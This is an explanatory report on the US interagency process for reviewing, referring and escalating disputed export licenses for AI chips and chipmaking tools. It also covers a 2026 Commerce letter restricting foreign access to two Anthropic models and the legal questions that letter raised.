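# How US departments review and dispute export licenses for AI chips and chipmaking tools

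## Export licenses for chips and chipmaking tools, and the four departments that review them

An export license is permission from the US government to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad for a stated use. Most exports don't need one, but advanced AI chips and the machines that make them generally do if they are going to China. This is because they are "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The same processor can train a shopping assistant or help design a weapon. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are now based on a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

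In Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*, Clinton (1995) gave the Departments of Defense, State and Energy the authority to review any license application that Commerce receives. (Defense has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. The order also named the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which State absorbed in 1999.) The departments have different missions and sometimes disagree about the same sale.

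### Which goods need a license, and who applies

The EAR control AI chips by performance, measured mainly as total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the EAR that contains most of the chip controls, requires a license for chips above set thresholds when they go to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The section also covers high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, and a list of machines that etch, deposit and pattern the layers of a chip. BIS (2024) added the memory and some of the machines that December.

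Other controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a seller needs a license for any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the seller knows it will help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. If the seller does not know how advanced the factory is, it still needs a license for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and know-how. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter.

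Exporters also need a license to ship chips to a Chinese company's data center in a third country. BIS (2026) reminded them in May that the requirement depends on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered, regardless of where the chips end up. In November, BIS issued an interim rule that tightened controls on sales to overseas data centers and added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary saw an increased risk that buyers would pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

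The printed regulations can mislead readers because they have been stricter than what BIS enforces. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for top chips worldwide. In May, BIS announced it would rescind the rule. More than a year later the text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The older license requirements for China stayed in force.

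The seller normally applies for the license, such as Nvidia or AMD for chips and Applied Materials for chipmaking tools. Foreign sellers may need one too, because the EAR also cover some goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2026, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over German-made sensors and software that went to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications group, without US licenses.

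### From filing to decision

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell chips to a Chinese cloud company. Part 750 of the EAR, BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, sets out the steps. Nvidia files a free application that describes the chips, the buyer, any other parties and the intended use. Once BIS has registered the application, it has nine days to ask for missing information, return the application because the sale needs no license, approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, or refer it to the other departments. BIS also considers how reliable each party is and reviews any available intelligence.

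After a referral, Defense, State and Energy each have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, which is chaired by a Commerce civil servant. From there it can go through two higher bodies to the president. The whole process has a 90-day limit, though several events pause the count. In the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, Congress urged Commerce to handle applications generally within 30 days, but did not make this binding.

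An approved license covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day it was issued. A license may also carry conditions, which are written limits on things such as quantity, users or use. A department with doubts about a sale can propose conditions instead of fully consenting or objecting. Officials told the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, that conditions take considerable effort to draft and are critical to containing the risk of a sale (*Export Controls*, 2025).

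BIS refuses a license in two stages. It first sends an intent-to-deny letter with the legal basis, the specific concerns (as far as national security allows) and any changes that would make it reconsider. Nvidia would have 20 days to respond. The denial becomes final unless BIS tells the company otherwise by the 45th day after the letter, and the company then has another 45 days to appeal. The applicant's appeal is separate from the departments' appeals against each other.

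BIS can also send an application back undecided, which is called a "return without action." It may do this, for instance, when it cannot correct a flaw that is crucial to processing. The company may file again, but BIS then treats the application as new and counts the days from zero.

### License standards

The EAR set a license standard for each class of item and buyer, and officials start from that standard when they decide whether to license a sale.

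Under a **presumption of approval**, officials grant the license unless they find a reason to deny it. This standard applies to chipmaking goods bound for factories in China when the user is headquartered in the United States or a close partner country and is not majority-owned by a Chinese company. Under a **presumption of denial**, officials deny the license unless they find a reason to grant it. This is the default for chipmaking goods that Chinese companies want for advanced production, and for the most powerful AI chips. Under **case-by-case review**, the rules favor neither outcome. Since January 2026, this standard has covered exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the seller can make a series of certifications. It also applies to some goods that have a foreign substitute not subject to US license requirements.

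The review standard affects whether companies apply at all. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more willing to file when they have a real chance of approval. Approval rates under the two standards are therefore hard to compare, since under a presumption of denial companies never apply for many of the sales that BIS would have refused.

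The review standard also determines how much the departments can argue about. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation behind them. If it fails to do so within 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection. The departments have nothing to dispute where the EAR prescribe a flat policy of denial, as they do for spacecraft and related items bound for China. They have a little room to argue under a presumption of denial, which a good case can overcome, and much more under case-by-case review. For AI chips, the general test is whether the export could add to a country's military strength in a way that upsets the balance in its region, and two officials reading the same file can honestly disagree about that.

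Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, said in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee* that only about 1 percent of applications traditionally reached the committee. Those that did tended to involve a new issue, a doubt about one of the parties, a rule that departments read differently, or a conflict with earlier decisions. The caseload jumped after new restrictions on Huawei and on SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, because, she said, those rules "did not clearly delineate what should be approved or denied." Officials who disliked an outcome that the rules plainly required were regularly told to get the rule changed.

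Some recorded disagreements, however, are not about the standard. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, because Commerce would then share more information about the case.

### What each department looks for

Commerce runs the system and also takes its own position on cases, with a particular focus on economic effects. Kim argued in the Bass, Berry & Sims article that if a Chinese buyer can get an equivalent product from a foreign supplier, a denial loses the American seller a sale without hurting the buyer. She insisted that Commerce does not plead for industry at the expense of national security, and that it joins the other departments in voting no where the danger is clear. Kim is a Commerce veteran, and the later disputes over Chinese buyers tested her account. Economic considerations can also count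 against the exporter, since ECRA calls for denying any export that would significantly harm the US defense industrial base.

The Defense Department mainly considers whether an export would strengthen the recipient's armed forces. Its Defense Technology Security Administration handles the reviews. BIS lists the department's primary concerns as national security items, regional stability items and encryption, and the chip controls fall within these categories.

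The Energy Department focuses on nuclear uses and draws on the National Nuclear Security Administration, its nuclear weapons and nonproliferation arm. It can review every license application, whatever the reason for the control. BIS lists only items controlled for nuclear nonproliferation as Energy's primary concern, which puts AI chips further from the department's main work, but powerful processors can run weapons simulations.

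State considers how a sale would affect relations with the recipient country and US aims there. It has the longest list of concerns of the four departments, including missile technology, regional stability, crime control and sanctions. Offices that report to its under secretary for arms control and international security handle the reviews.

Any of the three reviewing departments may tell Commerce that it does not need to see certain types of application. Kim wrote that all of them share the aim of preventing exports that harm national security, but they disagree about what counts as such harm when a case involves no obvious military or weapons use. Each department then interprets it according to its own mission and, to some extent, the current political climate, which makes predicting the result "like reading tea leaves" for a company.

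Intelligence agencies provide information for this process but don't decide cases. Under Clinton's order, representatives of the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on the dispute committees as nonvoting members. Kim likewise writes that intelligence officials may attend but neither vote nor make recommendations on cases. An agency with evidence that a buyer works for the Chinese military can present it to the committee, but needs a voting department to act on it.

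### Why outsiders see so little

ECRA requires Commerce to keep license applications and their contents from the public unless the secretary finds that release serves the national interest. The applicant learns the outcome and, after a denial, some of the reasons, but not the details of what each department said in the closed meetings.

The regulations and the executive order are public and specify exactly who has the right to do what, and by when, but they don't show whether officials comply. By GAO's count, BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal year 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, while the branch that reviews them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. These figures make delays plausible, but they don't explain why any particular application stalled.

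Auditors can find out more than outsiders because they can question the officials involved. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed on those conditions. BIS acknowledged doing this for five of the licenses, and said the removed conditions either repeated assurances from the exporter or did not fit the transaction. However, GAO was examining staffing and information sharing, and did not judge whether the licenses themselves were sound.

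Former officials can describe how the meetings work. Kim chaired them for six years, which gives her account weight, but she wrote it as counsel at a private law firm, to oppose an amendment in Congress that would have let one department's view dominate. Leaks to the press are often the only source on an ongoing dispute. They tend to come from people who want a particular result, and readers can seldom tell what was left out.

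Commerce must give Congress license information that the public has no right to see if the chair or senior minority member of the appropriate committee asks for it, according to the Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, invoked that right with Senator Elizabeth Warren over AI chip sales to China. Publication is much rarer, but on November 19, 2026, the same House committee released records of AI chip licenses for China from December 2025 through May 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD. Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)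 noted that all four Chinese companies the committee singled out are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, although some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses.

These records are far better evidence than a leak because they come from the government's own files and list buyers and quantities. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped," so they document permission, not delivery. The approvals cover about a quarter of the chips that companies sought, but those two totals alone do not show whether BIS had refused the rest, returned the applications or was still considering them. The count of approved chips also does not show whether Defense, State or Energy had objected.

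## Referral: what Commerce must send to the other departments

Of the steps the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can take in its first nine days with an application, only referral gives Defense, State and Energy a formal say. In a referral, BIS sends the registered application to the reviewing departments, along with the material they need to judge it. Executive Order 12981 contains the president's instructions to the departments, and BIS's *Part 750* turns them into regulation. The two texts mostly match, but they differ on what Commerce must send and on when the departments' deadline begins.

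### What counts as a referral

The order requires Commerce to send "the application and pertinent information," plus anything relevant from the applicant that Commerce cannot put into electronic form. Section 750.4 of the EAR also requires BIS to include "all necessary recommendations and analysis" and to send the package to all the departments at the same time. If BIS has already analyzed the buyer and the departments need that analysis, the application form alone is an incomplete referral. Neither text lists which documents are necessary, so in practice BIS largely decides.

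Section 750.3 alone does not make clear which applications BIS must refer. It directs BIS to decide applications without referral "to the maximum extent possible," but also gives Defense, State and Energy authority to review any application. The order resolves most of this ambiguity. Commerce may grant an application or move to deny it on its own only "if referral to other departments or agencies is not required," and the only exemption the order describes is for types of application that a department has chosen not to review.

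Under the EAR, a department's choice to waive review is called a Delegation of Authority. It covers a type of application rather than a single case, and each department makes its own. If Energy waived review of some class of chip exports, BIS would still have to send those applications to Defense and State.

Congress has put little of this into law. ECRA loosely requires a licensing procedure "with the participation of appropriate Federal agencies, as appropriate." Section 4817 of the U.S. Code makes the procedures of Executive Order 12981, or of a successor order, mandatory for licenses to export certain emerging and foundational technologies the government has identified as essential to national security. For other licenses, Congress added only its "sense" that Commerce should run export controls consistently with the order. A president could therefore change most of the referral procedure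 without new legislation. Clinton specified in the order that it creates no rights against the government, so an exporter cannot sue BIS for referring its application late or not at all.

### The first 39 days

BIS has nine days to refer an application, and the departments then have 30 days to respond. The remaining 51 of the 90 days are for appeals.

The count of days starts when BIS registers the application by entering it into its electronic system, not when the company files it. BIS must register a complete application "promptly" but has no fixed deadline for doing so. If a flaw prevents registration and BIS cannot reach the applicant, it returns the application and the count never starts.

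A department has 10 days after receiving the referral to tell BIS what is missing. BIS must then promptly ask the applicant for it. The order allows further rounds of questions if the answers are insufficient, but section 750.4 doesn't mention this.

GAO found that departments may recommend approval, approval with conditions, denial, or returning the application without action, although the regulation does not list the last option. Before making a recommendation, they can consult four specialist groups, all chaired by the State Department, that cover missile technology, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote sensing satellites. The missile group also reviews ordinary goods going to a country or user of missile concern, so it could review an AI chip order from a Chinese rocket institute.

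The EAR and the order differ on when the 30 days begin. Under the EAR, they run from "receipt of the initial referral," with a pause while the department waits for missing information. Under the order, they run from receipt of the referral "and all required information." Suppose BIS refers an application for AI chips to Defense on day 9. On day 15 Defense asks who owns the Chinese buyer, and the answer arrives on day 35. Under the EAR, Defense has 24 days left when the answer arrives, so its recommendation is due on day 59. The order appears to start the full 30 days on day 35, which would make the deadline day 65. The difference matters because a department that misses its deadline loses its objection.

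### Silence as consent

A department forfeits its objection if it misses the 30-day deadline or leaves out its legal reasons. This rule protects exporters from a department that never answers. It also puts a department with too few reviewers at a disadvantage, although asking for missing information in the first 10 days gives it some extra time.

A department that misses the deadline gives up its objection to BIS's decision, whether BIS approves or denies the license. The other departments' recommendations still count. If Defense misses the deadline, Energy properly recommends denial, and State recommends approval, the case goes to the Operating Committee because Energy and State disagree. If all three miss the deadline, BIS decides alone.

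### What stops the clock

Some waiting time does not count toward the deadlines. The table combines the pauses in the order with those in Part 750.

| Event | Limits on the pause |
|---|---|
| Delay that BIS and the applicant agree on | No maximum. BIS may ask questions, request documents or propose conditions. After an intent-to-deny letter, the parties may negotiate changes to the sale. |
| Request by a reviewing department for missing information | The department must first raise the gap within 10 days of the referral. The pause lasts until it receives the information. |
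| Pre-license check on the foreign buyer | Officials must request the check within 5 days of finding it necessary, and finish analyzing the result within 5 days. |
| Assurance from a foreign government about the use of the goods | Available only if BIS would otherwise reject the application. Commerce has 5 days to ask State, State has 10 days to approach the government, and BIS must issue the license within 5 days of receiving the assurance. |
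| Consultation with other governments, or multilateral review | Available only where an international arrangement requires it. |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days for certain sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria. Section 743.5 of the EAR requires notice in some other cases. |
| Satellite launches | Defense and the National Security Agency must approve plans to control technology transfer. |

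For chips going to China, the important pauses are for information, agreed delays and pre-license checks. A pre-license check uses government channels to find out whether the buyer is real and reliable. The rules limit how long officials have to order the check and analyze its result, but not how long the check takes. They also don't limit how long a foreign government can take to reply to a request for assurances. If the buyer or the Chinese government prevents a check, BIS takes that into account when deciding the application.

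Under the order, if officials miss the five- or ten-day limit for requesting a check or assurance, the clock does not pause, and the check or assurance has to fit within the normal deadlines. The order's pauses apply to every period it sets, including the departments' 30 days, whereas most of the pauses in Part 750 explicitly stop only the overall 90-day count.

### What the reviewers could actually see

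The rules are written as if referrals contain what reviewers need. GAO examined whether they do in GAO-25-107431, a June 2025 study that Senator Chuck Schumer requested. From February 2024 to June 2025, its auditors interviewed officials at BIS, Defense, Energy and State, read the written procedures for reviewing applications, and examined the computer systems the departments use to share files. They compared their findings with federal internal control standards, which call for managers to give outside partners the information they need. GAO did not report drawing a sample of license files, so the study can show that a problem exists but not how many applications it affects.

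Information about license applications is spread across four places. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system called CUESS, which reviewers at the other departments can use only intermittently, such as during long outages of other systems. It sends referrals through USXPORTS, a classified Defense system where the departments enter their recommendations. BIS keeps other reports on a classified SharePoint website, which outside reviewers need permission to access. When departments disagree about a case, BIS sends them more material by classified email before they meet.

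BIS assesses the risk that a foreign party will misuse goods or divert them to someone else in its Bona Fides Information Reports. Defense and Energy reviewers would want this information about an unfamiliar Chinese buyer, but BIS stores the reports on a SharePoint site and does not upload them to USXPORTS. Energy officials told GAO that they are not always aware that a report exists, so they may not know to look for it. Only a few staff at Defense and Energy had access to the site, and getting access for more people took time.

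This helps explain why some reviewers recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process. The officials acknowledged that this tactic wastes everyone's time. It also means a count of recorded objections will overstate how often the departments actually disagreed.

BIS officials acknowledged that no single system holds everything reviewers say they need, and suggested changing CUESS or creating a new classified portal for all the departments. BIS had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget request to begin modernizing its technology. But the departments disagreed about who should fix USXPORTS. Defense officials said USXPORTS was originally meant to be the official licensing database for the whole government, and that BIS does not use it that way. BIS replied that adding information-sharing functions to USXPORTS was Defense's job.

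GAO did not test BIS's practice against section 750.4, and it did not find that BIS had broken the referral rules. The practice may still fall short of those rules. If a risk report on the buyer counts as "necessary analysis," BIS should send it with the referral rather than leave reviewers to guess that it exists.

### Removed conditions

The second complaint in the GAO study was that BIS had removed agreed conditions from the seven licenses, according to Defense officials. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS had not told Defense, whose officials found out by accident when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new applications.

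BIS said the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard licensing provisions. It acknowledged removing conditions from five licenses, and said that three had conditions repeating assurances already given and two had conditions that did not fit the sale. BIS said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the two licenses outside this group.

BIS cited its November 2014 memorandum to the departments as its authority. It introduced a standard opening statement for every license, so that reviewers would no longer need to add conditions that only restated the EAR. Defense officials replied that the leaders of both departments had agreed the memorandum did not let BIS remove conditions unilaterally. They also called it outdated and confusing, and were unsure whether the reviewing departments had ever accepted it. Officials at State and Energy likewise said BIS's guidance had led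 to misinterpretation.

BIS may well be right about the individual conditions. A false assurance already voids a license, so a condition that repeats the assurance may add little. The procedural complaint is stronger, because a department may have dropped its objection to a sale in return for a condition, and it gains nothing from that agreement if BIS can later remove the condition without telling anyone. Seven licenses are a tiny share of the tens of thousands that BIS handles, but Defense found them by chance, so there may be more.

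BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that conflicted with the memorandum and to send such cases to dispute resolution instead. GAO was not convinced this would solve the problem, because in the seven cases BIS had removed the conditions after dispute resolution ended.

GAO recommended that Commerce write a long-term workforce plan, give the other departments access to all relevant information on each application, consult them before changing conditions they had recommended, and agree with them on written guidance for conditions. Commerce agreed with all four recommendations. Defense, Energy and State had no comments on the draft.

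### Acts that need no referral

Referral requires a license application. BIS has 14 days to answer a company's question about how the EAR classify a product and 30 days to give an advisory opinion, and Part 750 includes no referral step for either. Additions to the Entity List follow a separate procedure with its own committee.

BIS can also create a new license requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect without a published rule or a public comment period. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking tools going to China, often as a precursor to public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Under one "is informed" provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a single Commerce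 official gives or directs the notice, which may be oral if a written version follows within two working days.

### The Anthropic letter

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, an "is informed" letter requiring a license before it could give any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign employees at Anthropic's US offices. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Public reports traced the letter to another US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

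Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, presented the budget request to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 in his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked about the letter, he said it had not gone through interagency review and did not have to. He said BIS does not necessarily follow "the same kind of interagency process" for "is informed" letters as for licenses.

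On the referral rules alone, Kessler is right. Executive Order 12981 lets the departments review license applications, and on June 12 there was no application to review. Lutnick's letter only created the need to file one. If Anthropic had then applied for a license to serve a bank in London, the normal procedure would have given Defense, State and Energy 30 days to review the application.

But the letter also needed its own legal basis, and Lutnick cited two. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The provision names only BIS as giving this notice, which supports Kessler on procedure, but it is an odd basis for a worldwide requirement. Mayer Brown said it was unprecedented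 to use the provision against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) added that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The other basis is harder for Kessler to rely on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code, which is part of ECRA, lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export." But that power covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)," and subsection (a) requires a notice and comment period and an interagency process that includes Defense, Energy and State. The other departments therefore have a role before the letter, when the government decides which technologies are sensitive enough to control.

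Commerce could respond that this work was already under way. BIS had told GAO that State, Energy and Defense are core members of its Emerging Technology Steering Committee, and that such joint work is essential for evaluating technologies such as AI. That does not show that the departments had identified these two models, or similar ones, before June 12. In his reported answer, Kessler compared letters with licenses and did not address this point.

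Members of Congress noticed the issue within a week. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) announced that two Democrats and two Republicans had written to Lutnick on June 18 about his legal authority and review process. They asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access, and whether Commerce, if it meant to apply the control generally, would use the interagency process and public comment that they believed section 4817 required. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

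Other critics disputed whether Commerce had any power over the matter. They argued that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server receives an answer, not the model. Mayer Brown noted that under three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of cloud software did not count as an export. Gizmodo quoted Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, as calling the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all."

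Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's outputs and so extracts some of its abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay doubted that this argument would succeed, because BIS does not treat merely potential access to technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he found its legal framework plausible on its face, but thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export.

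Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on June 23. According to War on the Rocks, the company argued that no statute Commerce might invoke authorized such an order. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. He did so in a second letter, not a license, so by Kessler's reasoning the exemption would not have needed referral either. Commerce can therefore impose a requirement and lift it for chosen parties without giving the other departments their 30 days.

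On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether Commerce had the authority it claimed. In the withdrawal letter, which Spencer Fane also analyzed, Commerce reserved the right to reconsider and reimpose the requirement.

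## Escalation: the four levels at which a disputed license is decided

If the departments' recommendations conflict, the application goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair normally decides it alone. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. Officials call each step up an escalation. *Executive Order 12981* (1995) sets the rules for all four levels, and section 750.4 of the EAR repeats most of them.

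| Level | Who decides | How a case gets there | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce civil servant, after considering the views of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy | Automatically, when the reviewing departments disagree | 14 days after the deadline for recommendations |
| ACEP | Assistant secretaries of the four departments, by majority vote; Commerce's assistant secretary chairs | Written appeal from a Senate-confirmed official within 5 days of the chair's ruling | 11 days after notice of the appeal |
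| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries, by majority vote; the commerce secretary chairs | Letter from the head of a dissenting department within 5 days of ACEP's vote | 11 days after notice of the appeal |
| President | The president | Letter from the head of a dissenting department within 5 days of the Board's vote | No limit |

An acting official may sign in place of a Senate-confirmed one. Appeals to ACEP and the Board must cite both a statute and a regulation, but the letter to the president does not have to.

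### The Operating Committee

The chair considers the departments' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority. The commerce secretary appoints the chair, who works for Commerce, but someone else represents the department on the committee. The Department of Commerce's *Interagency Committee Consultation on Export Controls* (1971) already included this separation.

In her Bass, Berry & Sims article, Mi-Yong Kim, the former chair, compared the job to that of a neutral judge who applies the regulations and written policy to the facts. Clinton's order doesn't explain why a single civil servant has this much authority. As Kim understands it, the aim was to keep politics out of the first level and prevent any one department from dominating.

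In a House debate recorded in the Congressional Record as *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), Representative McCormick of Georgia said the chair most often rules for Commerce. He also said that, in BIS statistics for fiscal years 2017 through 2019, more than 10 percent of the time the chair appeared to have taken a position that only one other member supported. That would confirm that the chair can overrule a majority, but it wouldn't show favoritism toward Commerce, because the one supporting member could have been any of the four departments.

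The chair also considers anything the applicant presents in person at an open session of the committee. The EAR provides this opportunity, but the order does not mention it. Both require the chair to rule within 14 days, although according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Operating Committee (OC)*, the chair takes 14 days "on average."

Kim wrote that in recent years the vast majority of the chair's decisions reflected unanimous recommendations, even though cases reach the committee only because departments disagree. The most likely explanation is that departments change their positions after discussing the case and seeing more of the file. This would fit what officials told GAO about recommending denial just to get more information. It would also mean that most disputes end at the first level without any department being overruled.

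### The Advisory Committee on Export Policy

A career official who loses at the Operating Committee can appeal only by persuading a presidential appointee in the same department to sign the appeal within five days. This requirement probably filters out many minor disagreements.

The Commerce assistant secretary chairs ACEP and also casts the department's vote, so Commerce has one vote of four. A deputy assistant secretary may attend and vote in the assistant secretary's place. According to Kim, ACEP concentrates on cases where the regulations are unclear or where reasonable people on the Operating Committee could disagree. Its decisions also serve as guidance for similar applications later.

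ACEP has four votes, so it can tie. In 1995 it had five voting members, including one from the now-defunct Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so a full vote could not tie. Kim wrote that the Operating Committee chair's decision stands if there is a tie. Neither the 1995 order nor section 750.4 contains this rule, so the evidence for it is her account, but she was ACEP's executive secretary and well placed to know.

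It is less clear whether Commerce can appeal when the chair rules against it. The order allows appeals by a department that disagrees with "a licensing determination of the Department of Commerce," which seems to mean a department other than Commerce. The EAR give the right to "agencies," which Bureau of Industry and Security rules define as the other departments. But Representative Wild of Pennsylvania, who also spoke in the 2024 debate, included Commerce among the departments that can escalate a case. Either way, the commerce secretary can challenge a ruling by taking the matter to the Review Board.

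### The Review Board and the president

The Export Administration Review Board consists of the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of central intelligence are nonvoting members. A secretary may send the department's deputy head but nobody more junior.

The Board's power over a case depends on how the case reaches it. Usually, a case arrives on appeal from ACEP. The Board then decides by majority vote, and its decision is final unless a dissenting department appeals to the president within five days. The commerce secretary can also call a Board meeting on a case within five days of ACEP's vote, without waiting for another department to appeal.

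The second way is a referral by the commerce secretary, who may send the Board any license matter that raises national security or other major policy issues, and must do so if another Board member or the head of any other interested department asks. On its face, this would let the defense secretary take a chip license to the cabinet level without going through the first two committees. But in these cases the Board's role under the order is to "make recommendations" to the commerce secretary, who could presumably reject them. A department that wants a binding vote therefore has to appeal in the ordinary way. Section 750.4 does not mention this route.

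The president has no deadline and no standard for deciding on the license. The order requires only that a letter from the head of the dissenting department arrive in time.

### How the steps add up to 90 days

The table shows the latest day each step can happen if everyone takes the maximum time and nothing pauses the clock. Day 0 is the day BIS registers the application.

| Step | Days allowed | Latest day |
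|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application | 9 | 9 |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee chair rules | 14 | 53 |
| A department appeals to ACEP | 5 | 58 |
| ACEP votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals to the Review Board | 5 | 74 |
| Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

Section 2 of the order requires the government to resolve every application or refer it to the president within 90 calendar days of registration. The deadlines for the individual stages add up to exactly 90 days, so if one committee runs a day over, a later one has to make up the day. The president's own deliberations come after the 90 days and have no deadline.

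In his report to Congress on the order, the White House's *Revisions to the Export Control Regulations* (1995), Clinton said the 90 days run from the day a company submits its application, not from registration.

An applicant may also have to wait longer for a final denial. If the departments' dispute ends in a decision to deny on day 90, BIS has five days to send its intent-to-deny letter, and the 45-day wait that follows could put the final denial at day 140.

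Reviewing departments face a consequence for missing a deadline, but neither the order nor section 750.4 sets one for the chair, ACEP or the Board. If one of them is late, the application stays at that level.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average processing time of 62 days per application in 2025, up from 60 in 2024. That is well under the 90-day limit, but the departments should have finished with an undisputed application by day 39. Few applications are disputed, so the average suggests that pauses or overruns are common in ordinary cases too, although some very old applications could be raising it. Exporters to China describe much longer waits. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), 66 percent of companies had had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent for one to two years.

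### Three imaginary chip disputes

Suppose an American company applies to sell H200-class chips, which are reviewed case by case, to a Chinese cloud company. In all three examples below, Commerce wants to approve the sale, no department changes its mind, and the losing side appeals whenever it can.

In the first example, Defense recommends denial, while State and Energy join Commerce in favoring approval. The Operating Committee chair will probably approve the license. Defense appeals to ACEP and loses 3–1. The defense secretary then appeals to the Review Board by writing to the commerce secretary, and Defense loses again by the same vote. Only the president can now reverse the approval. The appeals have delayed the license, which the chair could have approved on day 53 but which is still not final on day 90.

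The chair could also have sided with Defense. If State or Energy then appealed, ACEP would overturn the denial 3–1. If neither got an appointee to sign an appeal, the denial would become final on day 58, even though three of the four departments had wanted to approve the sale. This is the only way Defense could win without the president or another department's vote.

The chair has the most power in the second example, where Commerce and State favor approval while Defense and Energy favor denial. Defense would appeal an approval, and State would appeal a denial. In either case ACEP ties 2–2 and, under the rule Kim described, the chair's decision stands, so a civil servant decides the case even though political appointees have voted on it.

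What happens next is unclear. Under both the order and the EAR, a department that dissents from ACEP's decision can appeal to the Board, but both texts describe that decision as a majority vote, and a tie leaves no majority to dissent from. The losing side could ask the commerce secretary to refer the case to the Board, but the Board would then only advise. If the Board did hear the case as an appeal, it could also split 2–2. Kim's rule covers ties at ACEP, and neither the order nor the EAR has a rule for ties at the Board. A literal reading might also rule out a formal appeal to the president, since that too is for departments that dissent from a majority vote. But nothing in the order stops a cabinet secretary from raising the matter with the president directly.

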